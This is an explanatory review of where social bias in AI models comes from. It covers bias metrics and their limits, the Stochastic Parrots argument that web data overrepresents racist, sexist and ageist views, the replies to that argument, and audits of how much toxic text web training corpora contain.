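# Where algorithmic bias comes from: overrepresented harmful content in web data and the rival explanations

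## What social bias in a model is, how it is measured, and where it could enter

Social bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a systematic difference in how the model represents or treats people by race, sex, age or another group trait. It occurs in both language models, which write text, and image models, which label or generate pictures. One example is how a model interprets the sentence "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient" and the same sentence with "her" in place of "him". The grammar of both sentences requires the pronoun to refer to the physician. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, on sentences of this type and compared the probabilities it gave to the two occupations. The model gave the correct occupation the higher probability in 94% of the sentences where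 the pronoun matched the job's gender stereotype, and in 67% of those where it did not.

Models learn to associate physicians with men by training on enormous amounts of text, not from a rule written by a programmer, so most explanations of bias start with the text. One influential explanation is that models are biased because racist, sexist and ageist views are more common in web data than in the population. Rival explanations are that the bias comes from ordinary, non-hostile text, from gaps in whose views the data includes, from the learning procedure itself, or from what developers do with a model after its main training.

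### How a model learns from data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from a target, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions of examples.

A language model learns to predict the next word. Given "The nurse said that", the network outputs a probability for each word in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of whichever word came next in the source text. If "she" follows more often than "he", a network that favours "she" makes smaller errors. Training does not distinguish between rules of grammar, statistics about nurses and prejudices. Older models such as Google's BERT instead learn to fill in blanked-out words, using the text on both sides. Researchers designed several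 standard bias tests for these older models.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures with captions. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another turns the caption into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and caption belong together and less similar when they don't. The trained model can score how well any phrase fits any picture, including how well "a criminal" fits a stranger's face. Image generators produce a picture from a caption. In the common design, called a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a captioned picture and train the network to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise. A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify age, sex or skin colour, so the network fills them in based on patterns in the training pictures.

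### The stages at which bias can enter

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses a story about two colleagues to show that similar biases can have different causes and need different fixes. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds more records of women and retrains, and the gap narrows. Her co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes because his labels are human ratings of candidates, and more ratings from the same raters carry the same prejudice.

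A modern language or image model passes through more hands than either of these, and bias could enter at every stage.

| Stage | What happens | How bias could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Developers gather text and images, mostly from the web | People who post a great deal count for more than people who post little or nothing |
| Filtering | Programs discard spam, poor writing and abuse | A toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for abuse, may throw out harmless text in a minority dialect |
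| Labelling | People or programs attach captions, categories or ratings | Annotators can write their own prejudices into the labels |
| Pretraining | In the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict web-scale data | The model picks up the associations in the data and may strengthen them |
| Post-training | Example answers, feedback and reinforcement learning turn the pretrained model into an assistant | Raters may reward answers that suit one group's tastes, or that merely sound fair |
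| Use | People and companies put the model to work | An employer may rely on the model for decisions that nobody tested it on |

Suresh and Guttag trace such problems to seven sources. *Historical bias* arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", because the world that the data records is unequal. *Representation bias* comes from a skewed sample. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and classifiers trained on it were worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. *Measurement bias* comes from a poor proxy, such as using arrests to measure crime when police watch some neighbourhoods more closely. *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups that differ. For example, a general tool for analysing tweets classified a local rapper's lyrics as aggressive when young people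 in Chicago quoted them. *Learning bias* comes from the training method, as when compressing a model preserves rare patterns less well than frequent ones. *Evaluation bias* comes from the test. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so a system could fail on their faces and still score well. *Deployment bias* is a mismatch between a model's purpose and its use, as when a court uses a score for the risk of reoffending to set the length of a sentence.

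*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) keeps all seven sources on the list and adds two more. It gives an Indian example of deployment bias: engineers designed a fingerprint identification system under controlled conditions, and officials then installed it at ration shops used by labourers with worn fingertips.

In these terms, the claim that the web overrepresents harmful views is closest to representation bias, since the sample of opinion would be skewed. The claim that ordinary text is enough to teach stereotypes is closer to historical bias. The distinction matters because more representative sampling would fix only representation bias. Suresh and Guttag point out that collecting more data of the same kind will probably do nothing about historical bias, although a developer might offset it by deliberately sampling unevenly.

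### Hostility, stereotypes and unequal treatment

A model can insult people, stereotype them or treat them worse than others, and it can do any one of these without the other two. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the three. Derogatory and toxic language openly attacks or demeans a group. Stereotyping attaches a general and usually negative trait to a group. Discrimination distributes opportunities or resources unequally. The survey classifies discrimination as an *allocational* harm and the other two as *representational* harms. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds *quality-of-service* harm, where a system works less well for some of its users.

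A reply can express a stereotype without being hostile. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks for advice for a new data engineer. The answer is about finding useful data sources when the user describes the engineer as male, and about building technical skills when the user describes the engineer as female. Both replies are friendly, and a toxicity classifier would not flag either one. The assumption that the man already has the skills shows only when the two replies are compared.

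Different kinds of bias can also have different causes. Harmful content, meaning text or images that express hostility or contempt towards a group, is an obvious source of slurs, but the data engineer's advice could come from thousands of polite pages that happen to mention men. Unequal treatment can also occur without a stereotype about the group. Gallegos and colleagues count a decision as indirect discrimination when it never considers group membership but relies on a proxy for it. If an experiment removes abusive pages and the model then produces fewer slurs, it has found a cause of slurs, but other kinds of bias must be measured separately to find out whether those pages cause them too.

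### Three measures of association

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures bias in word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly 100 to 500 for each word, which a program learns from text so that words that often appear together get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced WEAT in 2017, adapting it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure bias by how quickly people respond to words. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, WEAT uses the similarity of embeddings instead of response times.

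Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, give an example with four word lists. The target lists are $S$ (math, algebra, geometry, calculus) and $T$ (poetry, literature, symphony, sculpture). The attribute lists are $A$ (male, man, boy, brother, he) and $B$ (female, woman, girl, sister, she). For each target word $c$, the test computes how much closer it lies to the male words than to the female ones:

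$$g(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(c,a) \; - \; \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(c,b)$$

The score is the difference between the two target lists, divided by the standard deviation over all the target words:

$$\text{WEAT} = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{s \in S} g(s) \; - \; \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in T} g(t)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{c \,\in\, S \cup T} g(c)}$$

Suppose the mathematics words lean male by 0.05 on average, the arts words lean female by 0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.06. The score is then 0.10 / 0.06, or about 1.7. A score of zero would mean no difference. The score cannot reach 2, because a wider gap between the lists also increases the standard deviation. For the same reason, the WEAT score reflects how cleanly the two lists separate much more than how far apart they are. A gap of 0.01 would give the same score if the standard deviation were 0.006.

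*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) compares whole sentences. Paid crowd workers in the United States wrote pairs that differ only in the group they mention, such as a complaint about "so many gross old people at the beach" and the same complaint about young people. The finished set has 1,508 pairs and covers nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, religion and age. To score a sentence, the test hides each of the shared words in turn, takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden word, and adds these up. The words that name the group stay visible and are not scored, since a model may give "John" a higher probability than "Shaniqua" only because John is a more common name. The final figure is the share of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher total, and 50% is neutral.

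BERT scored 60.5%, and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1% and 67.0%. Nangia and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the differences, because RoBERTa had also trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which probably contain more prejudice than Wikipedia does. But ALBERT trained only on the Wikipedia articles and books that BERT used, and it scored highest. The models also differ in size and design, so comparing their three scores cannot isolate the effect of the data. The scores for single traits are even less reliable. Only 87 pairs concern age, and BERT scored 55.2% on them. A perfectly neutral model would score at least that far from 50% by chance more than one time in three.

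StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, covers race, gender, religion and profession. Each item offers a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped one and a meaningless one. For example, "My mother is very" can be followed by the stereotyped "overbearing" or the anti-stereotyped "accomplished". The stereotype score is again the share of items where the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, with 50% as neutral. The meaningless option tests basic language ability, and a combined score penalises both bias and poor language ability. StereoSet measures the probability of the words that change, given the words that stay. CrowS-Pairs does the reverse. StereoSet's scores can therefore be skewed by how common or rare the changed words are. Crowd workers recruited by Nangia and colleagues checked samples of both datasets and judged 80% of the CrowS-Pairs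 examples valid, compared with 62% for StereoSet.

Both tests count how often a model leans one way but ignore how strongly. Gallegos and colleagues also report doubts about the 50% mark, since it is not obvious that a fair model should find a stereotype and its reversal equally likely. The stereotypes in the tests are also mostly American. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) describes how researchers outside the United States have replaced references to star quarterbacks and added kinds of bias that the English tests lack, such as caste.

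### How well the scores predict behaviour

The main weakness of these measures is that they poorly predict what a model does in an application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, raised and lowered the bias of word embeddings, used each version in a program that resolves pronouns or detects hate speech, and measured how unequally the program performed across groups. Over hundreds of models in English and Spanish, WEAT scores and unequal performance were positively correlated in a handful of conditions, but in most they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

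Part of that failure came from comparing different things. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noted that earlier work had used a WEAT score for mathematics and arts to predict errors about physicians and secretaries. When they drew the word lists from the application's own test data, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias, but little or none with others. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took an internal measure that had correlated well with application bias, computed it on a different set of sentences, and found almost no correlation (r² = 0.025).

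A model's ranking on abstract bias tests may not hold on ordinary writing tasks. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) had seven models write bedtime stories, short character sketches and exercises for English learners about people in 40 occupations. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three abstract tests. On the writing tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average.

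Sivakumar and colleagues report contrary evidence. They measured the difference in how often a model chooses an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female, using the same measure before and after turning the sentences into multiple-choice questions. Across occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models. The finding is solid, but the "application" here is the same set of sentences in another format, so the study shows that a bias persists through a change of wording but leaves open whether it carries over to a different task.

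*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which signal membership of the elite. When a prompt forced the models to guess social status from a surname alone, elite names drew more high-status guesses than common ones in every model, by 6 to 62 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in seven of the eight. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who had identical qualifications but different surnames. In five models the effect of an elite name was demonstrably tiny, and no model showed a clear and sizeable one. How strongly a model associated surnames with status did not predict the effect on its decisions (r = 0.20, p = 0.63), although eight models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely. Other audits have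 found that names do affect decisions. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, reported in 2024 that names shifted hiring and salary recommendations for equally qualified candidates.

One plausible reason for the disagreement is that the tests give the model different amounts of other relevant information. Abdullah X's applicants came with four kinds of relevant evidence. In the pronoun questions, Llama 3 8B's choices differed between male and female pronouns by an average of 49 percentage points when the grammar left the answer open, and by 7 when the grammar determined it.

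## The argument that racist and ageist views are overrepresented online

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) contains the best-known version of the claim that web data overrepresents harmful views. The claim takes up about a page, and most of the paper is about the costs and risks of building ever larger language models. A "stochastic parrot" is a model that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. Bender and colleagues argue that a dataset covering much of the web does not necessarily represent the views of humanity just because it is so large.

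### From internet users to training data

The argument starts with uneven internet access, which makes web text overrepresent young people and people in developed countries. Developers also draw heavily on particular sites. OpenAI built the training data for its model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls.

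Moderation then drives some people away from sites that are in principle open to everyone. Bender and colleagues cite Jones, who documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who sent them. Jones found that harassment affected many groups, including domestic abuse victims, trans people, immigrants and disabled people. As these users contribute less, the site develops to suit those who remain, and the imbalance grows.

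People who feel unwelcome on the big sites may write elsewhere, where a crawler, the program that collects web pages by following links, may not find what they write. The paper gives the example of older adults in the US and UK, some of whom prefer blogs to larger social media sites for sensitive subjects. Lazar and colleagues studied older bloggers who discuss what counts as age discrimination and how it affects them. A crawler is less likely to reach a small community of blogs like this than blogs with many links in and out.

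Developers make the last selection when they filter the data. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to select web pages that resembled Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books, and nobody measured what else it discarded. The developers of another large dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, dropped every page that contained any of about 400 banned words. Most of the words relate to sex, so the rule also removes pages written by and for LGBTQ people.

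Bender and colleagues conclude that each stage favours people who hold a "hegemonic" viewpoint, meaning the outlook of a society's dominant groups. For US and UK English, they write, "white supremacist and misogynistic, ageist, etc. views are overrepresented in the training data". They mean relative to the general population, so such views need not be common. If 2% of people held a view and 4% of pages expressed it, the data would overrepresent it twofold, but it would still be uncommon.

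All of this evidence concerns whose writing reaches the dataset. It shows that white supremacist views are overrepresented only if those views count as part of the dominant outlook. That is plausible if "white supremacist" covers any assumption that favours white people, but much less obvious if it means open racism, which many members of the dominant group reject. Bender's lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021) cover the same stages under the heading "A large dataset is not necessarily diverse", a more modest conclusion that the evidence supports.

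### Three claims to test separately

For overrepresented views to explain the bias of a trained model, three things must be true:

1. Harmful views are more common in the training data than among people.
2. Models take up views roughly in proportion to their frequency in the data.
3. Harmful content, and not something else in the data, produces the bias that tests measure.

To test the claim about frequency, researchers need to count the views in the text and survey the population for the same views. To test the claim about proportion, they need models trained on known mixtures of text. To test whether harmful content causes the bias, they have to remove that content, retrain the model and measure the bias again.

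A model could learn harmful views even if they were no more common in its training data than among people. Officer, Thiyagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Ageism, Healthy Life Expectancy and Population Ageing*, analysed survey answers from 83,034 people in 57 countries and classified 24% as highly ageist and 32% as moderately ageist. A representative sample of human opinion would therefore contain a lot of ageism.

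Bender and colleagues also attribute bias to text that isn't hostile. In a later section, they describe a continuum of biased language, from slurs to phrases such as "women doctors", which treat a doctor as a man unless the writer specifies otherwise. They also cite a finding that texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction too often, which could explain why BERT associates disability with negative words. A news report on a shooting can contribute to that pattern without expressing contempt for people with mental illness. This part of the paper overlaps with the rival explanation that ordinary text is enough to teach stereotypes.

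### What the demographic figures can show

Bender and colleagues infer from who writes online that racist, sexist and ageist views are overrepresented there. They do not count these views in any dataset or compare them with a survey of the population. They do cite a finding that GPT-2's training data included 63,000 documents from Reddit forums that the site had already banned or later banned, but that count cannot show overrepresentation without a comparable figure for the public.

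The Reddit figures come from the Pew Research Center report *Nearly Eight-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (Barthel, Stocking and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed 288 American users. Bender and colleagues report only the users' age and sex, but the same table shows that 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 24% of US adults, and 19% called themselves conservative, compared with 35%. Users were also more likely to have a college degree (42% against 28%). Liberals can hold racist or sexist views, but guessing Reddit users' prejudices from their politics would probably lead to the opposite conclusion from guessing them from their age and sex.

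Reddit's users also mostly did not write the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains that the dataset consists of pages linked in Reddit posts that had a score of at least 3 from other users' votes. A 25-year-old man may well have chosen a page, but anyone could have written it. Those choices still carried a lot of weight in GPT-3's training. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), an enlarged version of this dataset made up 22% of the training examples, compared with 3% from Wikipedia and 60% from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. GPT-3 trained on the Reddit-linked text 2.9 times on average and on the filtered Common Crawl text 0.44 times, so a page in the first set counted six to seven times as much as one in the second.

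Young men are more prejudiced than other people in some ways but not in others. For ageism, Officer and colleagues found that people who were younger, male or less educated were more likely to hold highly ageist attitudes. But such attitudes were far less common in high-income countries (8% of participants) than in low- and lower-middle-income ones (39%). The web overrepresents young people, which would make ageist views more common online, but it also overrepresents rich countries, which would make them less common. Whether ageist views are overrepresented overall therefore depends on whether the comparison is with Americans or with everyone in the world.

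Survey data support the inference fairly well for sexism. King's College London's *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026) reports a survey in 29 countries in which traditional views about who makes the decisions in a marriage were twice as common among Gen Z men, whose birth years run from 1997 to 2012, as among male Baby Boomers. Among women, 18% of Gen Z and 6% of Baby Boomers agreed that a wife should always obey her husband.

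For racism, the evidence mostly points the other way. In a 2024 survey of more than 60,000 Americans, summarised by the youth research firm YPulse, people aged 18 to 29 had the lowest "racial resentment" of any age group, while their agreement with sexist statements was only slightly below average. But racial resentment is a narrow measure. The New Republic's *The Shocking Truth About Gen Z Voters Is That They're Pretty Great* explains that it captures the belief that racial inequality comes from minorities' own failings, not belief in biological inferiority. The study *Less is More* found that younger white Americans scored lower on the scale, but their answers were more closely tied to old-fashioned dislike of Black people. Antisemitic views, however, were more common among the young in a poll of over 3,400 American voters, reported in Jewish Insider's *New Yale Youth Poll finds younger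 voters hold decidedly more antisemitic beliefs* (2026). They were most common among people who rely on social media for news.

Most of these surveys are also too recent to describe the Reddit users of 2016. Nearly all of those users who were adults under 30 were born before 1997. The surveys are better evidence about the method of inference, which gives a different answer for each prejudice.

### People who post and people who don't

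People who write more online make up more of a training dataset, whereas a survey of users counts each person once. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, used 18 months of data on Reddit accounts. They found that 3.1% of active accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, but those accounts wrote 33.3% of everything on the site, toxic or not. With a looser definition of toxicity, the share of accounts that had posted a toxic comment rose as high as 33.1%. A site could therefore produce a large amount of abuse even if its typical user is tolerant. This is a better argument for overrepresentation than the users' age and sex.

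Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021), in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, compared online comments with those the general public would write. They collected about 6.5 million comments on posts from the Facebook pages of 33 news outlets in October 2018. They then showed some of those posts to a representative sample of 2,200 Americans, including people who would not normally comment, and asked what they would write. A toxicity classifier scored every comment from 0 to 1. The real comments averaged 0.330, which was 77% higher than the sample's average of 0.186.

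This is good evidence that Facebook comments are ruder than what the public would write. Part of the gap may come from the survey setting, because even respondents who said they posted on Facebook wrote milder comments than the real ones. Kim and colleagues also found that showing respondents the most toxic of the popular comments first raised the average toxicity of what they wrote from 0.21 to 0.33. People's comments can be harsher than their opinions, so a count of hostile text may overstate how many people hold hostile views.

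However, the classifier measured disrespectful language in general, and most rude comments about politics have nothing to do with race or age. Kim and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to intolerance, which people can express politely. The study makes the frequency claim more plausible for insults and slurs, but it does not test whether racist, sexist or ageist opinions are overrepresented.

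### Too much harmful text or too few other voices

Much of the evidence in *Stochastic Parrots* is about text that never reaches the model, including posts by suspended Twitter users and older bloggers, and pages removed by word filters. Leaving this text out can change what a model learns about a group even if the amount of harmful text stays the same.

Suppose the web had 100 pages about old age, of which 10 insult old people, 10 argue against ageism and 80 do neither. If a crawler misses nine of the pages against ageism, the share of insulting pages rises only from 10% to 11%, but the ratio of insulting pages to pages against ageism rises from 1:1 to 10:1.

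The remedies differ. Deleting the ten insulting pages would remove the hostility but leave the model with a single page on what is wrong with age discrimination. Adding the missing blogs would restore the arguments without removing the insults. People who write about abuse often quote it, so deletion can widen the gap by removing their pages. Bender and colleagues point out that it can also remove text by groups that have reclaimed slurs, and they prefer adding text to weeding it out. They propose seeking out communities that the web underrepresents, an idea inspired by the use of oral histories in efforts to decolonise education. They also want developers to budget for documentation and to collect only as much data as they can document.

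### Goldberg's criticism and the replies

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with most of the Stochastic Parrots paper but objected to its focus on size. He argued that a small model trained on bad data can be just as racist or sexist as a large one, so the title's question of whether models can be too big distracts from the quality of the data. When Gebru answered that "size" included the size of the dataset, Goldberg replied that the paper shows only that size is not enough to ensure diversity. He was right about the evidence on who writes online, but the paper does give a reason to limit the size of datasets, which is that nobody can properly document a very large one after collecting it.

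In the comments beneath the essay, romanwerpachowski pointed out that the alternative, a smaller, curated dataset, can miss small groups altogether. A German credit dataset that researchers often use has 1,000 entries, too few to show the problems of a minority such as the Sorbs, who number about 60,000. Curators' own prejudices also affect which communities they think deserve a large sample.

Goldberg's other objection was that the paper, as he read it, required models to reflect the world as its authors think it should be. He held that a model which reflects language as people use it is at least as legitimate. A historian may want a model that keeps the prejudices of its sources, and a program trained without slurs cannot recognise them. Some commenters answered that the paper describes risks and does not prescribe how every model should behave. Goldberg accepted that this reading was possible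 and said he would have little objection to it.

Other replies questioned whether web text shows how people use language. The commenter DeNeutoy, citing Bender, wrote that web text is not a natural sample of language use. MadamePratolungo accused Goldberg of treating the part of the internet that developers can collect as if it were the world. Goldberg answered that he had never equated the two, and that text from Reddit shows how people write on Reddit, which is what some users want. MadamePratolungo then gave the example of GPT-3, which associated Muslims with terrorism although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent. Goldberg's answer is a fair defence of a model built to study Reddit, but it is weak when applied to a general assistant, because the assistant's users have no reason to want Reddit's view of Muslims.

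Goldberg also conceded that current models probably do not reflect even their own training data accurately, because they overrepresent common events and underrepresent rare ones. This complicates the claim that models take up views in proportion to their frequency. If he is right, a model could express an openly white supremacist view less often than that view appears in its training data, even if the data overrepresent it compared with the population. The same tendency would strengthen everyday assumptions, such as that a doctor is a man, because so much of the text already fits them.

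## How much racist, sexist and ageist text web corpora contain

The most direct way to test whether harmful views are overrepresented is to count them. Researchers have done this for many of the large public text collections, or corpora, that developers use to train language models. Their figures range from a fraction of 1% of documents to more than 17%, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

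### Measured rates

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, made one of the first counts. They randomly sampled 1% of the files in Common Crawl's late-2020 release, which gave about 5.8 million web pages after filtering by language. They ran three hate-speech detectors on those pages: a neural network trained on social media posts, a simpler statistical model trained on web forums and Twitter, and a list of hateful words and phrases. The three totals were similar, but the detectors found different kinds of page: the word list picked up racial slurs, the statistical model also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the neural network's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence towards ethnic groups.

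Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, examined GPT-2's training data and OpenWebText, a public replica of it. They used Perspective, a Google service that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely readers are to find it toxic, and counted a document as toxic at 0.5 or above. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) uses the same threshold for the training data of DeepMind's Gopher model. Perspective's main score covers rudeness in general, so a document can reach 0.5 without mentioning any group. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran a different classifier on every sentence of ten corpora and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence.

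In one of the newer audits, *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) and FineWeb, a more recent filtered version of Common Crawl. They told it to distinguish pages that promote a harm from pages that only discuss it, such as a history of riots. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier called SafeLM to rate the harm level of a large part of Dolma 3, a current open corpus, from 0 to 5. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports a toxicity count for 83.6 million Hindi documents.

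| Corpus | Source | What counts as a hit | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, late 2020 | Luccioni and Viviano | Statistical model, neural network or word list (three or more matches) flags the page as hate speech | 4.0%, 5.2% or 6.4% |
| GPT-2's training data | Gehman and colleagues | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| OpenWebText | Gehman and colleagues | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
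| Gopher's training data | *Scaling Language Models* | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 0.6% |
| OpenWebText | Elazar and colleagues | At least one toxic sentence | 16.5% |
| C4 | Elazar and colleagues | At least one toxic sentence | 5.8% |
| Common Crawl, C4, FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | Page promotes any of five harms | 4.1%, 2.1%, 3.9% |
| Common Crawl, C4, FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | Page promotes hate or violence | 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.3% |
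| Dolma 3 | Minder and colleagues | Harm level of 3 or more | 4.7% |
| Hindi web text | *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* | Toxicity score of 4 or more | 0.6% |

Hateful pages are a small part of the toxic total. In the Common Crawl sample that Mendu and colleagues labelled, more than half of the toxic pages were sexual, and many others concerned illegal activities or self-harm. The audit may have classed some racist or sexist pages as "ideological harm", a category that covers misinformation and political radicalisation. Even with that whole category added to hate and violence, the share would be no more than 0.9% in FineWeb and 0.4% in Common Crawl.

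The share of documents that developers filter out as toxic can reflect a cut-off they chose rather than a measured rate of toxic text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss language model, describes removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. The developers chose that cut-off, and the same rule would remove 5% of a corpus that contained almost no abuse.

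### Sentences, documents and thresholds

OpenWebText appears in the table at both 2.1% and 16.5%. The two teams used different classifiers and different units of text. Perspective gave each document a single score, so one nasty sentence in a long article may have had little effect. Elazar and colleagues would have counted the whole article because of that sentence.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, show how rarely the same type of classifier flags a single sentence. They ran it on sentences that mention people in Common Crawl pages from August 2024, and it flagged between 0.21% and 0.89% of them, depending on the people's sex and origin. Suppose the true figure is 0.6% everywhere. The chance that a document of $n$ sentences contains at least one flagged sentence is then

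$$1 - 0.994^{\,n}$$

If sentences average 23 words, the median C4 document has about 10 sentences and the median OpenWebText document about 28. The formula then gives 5.8% for C4 and 15.5% for OpenWebText, close to the table's 5.8% and 16.5%. Document length alone could therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the two corpora.

Length also explains why academic papers look more toxic than C4. In peS2o, a corpus of papers, 9.6% of documents contained a flagged sentence. The median paper is 20 times as long as the median C4 page, so this works out at only about one flagged sentence in 2,000. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that highly toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as average, and that books scored as the most toxic type of text in the Pile, another large corpus.

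Counting sentences avoids this problem, but the results can't be compared with page counts. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) found hate speech in 0.34% of the sentences in a close copy of BERT's training corpus of Wikipedia articles and books, and in a somewhat larger share of those in BabyLM, a small corpus that includes a lot of text for children. The similar figure for FineWeb, where 0.3% of pages promote hate or violence, therefore doesn't show that Wikipedia and books are as hateful as the web.

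Thresholds matter at least as much. Luccioni and Viviano required three matches from their word list to count a page. The share would have been 17.8% with one match and 1.2% with ten. The choice of detector has a similar effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Perspective flagged 0.11% of sentences about Western men, while a common list of banned words flagged 2.3% of the same sentences.

### False alarms in a rare category

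In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) criticise earlier audits for relying on small samples, which can miss rare clusters of toxic pages. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages so that researchers can search for particular phrases and read the surrounding passages. Sample size is a lesser problem for estimating an overall share. With a random million pages, the margin of error on a share of 0.3% is about 0.01 percentage points, and the error from the classifier's mistakes can be far larger.

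Suppose that 3,000 of a million pages, or 0.3%, are hateful. A classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other pages will flag 2,400 hateful pages and 19,940 others. The reported rate will be 2.2%, more than seven times the true one, and only about one flagged page in nine will be hateful.

If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can correct the estimate. Let $q$ be the share of pages flagged, $r$ the share of hateful pages that the classifier finds, and $f$ the share of other pages that it wrongly flags. The true share $p$ is

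$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.02234 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 0.3%. But the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the researchers had measured $f$ as 2.2% instead of 2%, they would have gotten 0.04%.

Minder and colleagues found this kind of inflation in their own data. The SafeLM classifier placed 1.0% of Dolma 3 documents in its most severe level. When Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, reassessed 975 of them, it agreed with that rating for 2.7% and judged 61% to be benign. Typical mistakes included website registration records, safety data sheets and source code. If Claude's judgements are right, SafeLM correctly placed only about 0.03% of the corpus in that level. The check covered only documents that SafeLM had flagged as harmful, so it doesn't measure how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

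The audit by Mendu and colleagues is harder to dismiss as a product of false alarms, because GPT-4o put so few pages in the hate category. On 491 pages labelled by human experts, it found 61% of those that promoted hate or violence, and 73% of the pages it flagged were correct. Even if every flagged FineWeb page were hateful, a detection rate of 61% would put the true share at about 0.5%. The true share could also be well below 0.3%, because hateful pages made up 9% of the test set, and false alarms make up a larger share of flagged pages when hateful pages are rarer. On this evidence, Luccioni and Viviano's 4% to 6% is probably much too high as an estimate of pages that promote hatred.

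### What detectors flag by mistake and what they miss

Classifiers also make more errors on some kinds of text than others. A classifier trained on examples in which "gay" appears mostly in insults will treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Harmless uses of identity words greatly outnumber offensive ones, so even a low error rate can inflate counts of offensive text. Elazar and colleagues counted 13.5 million harmless mentions of minority groups in OpenWebText and 149,000 possibly offensive ones. Wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless mentions would add 135,000 to the possibly offensive count, nearly doubling it.

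Dialect causes similar errors. Gehman and colleagues warn that Perspective has a well-documented racial bias, so filtering with it could remove text by African American writers. *Dolma* (2024), which describes another corpus, tested whether the corpus's toxicity classifier flagged English from some countries more than others. This check is useful, but a classifier could pass it and still misclassify a dialect spoken by a minority within one country.

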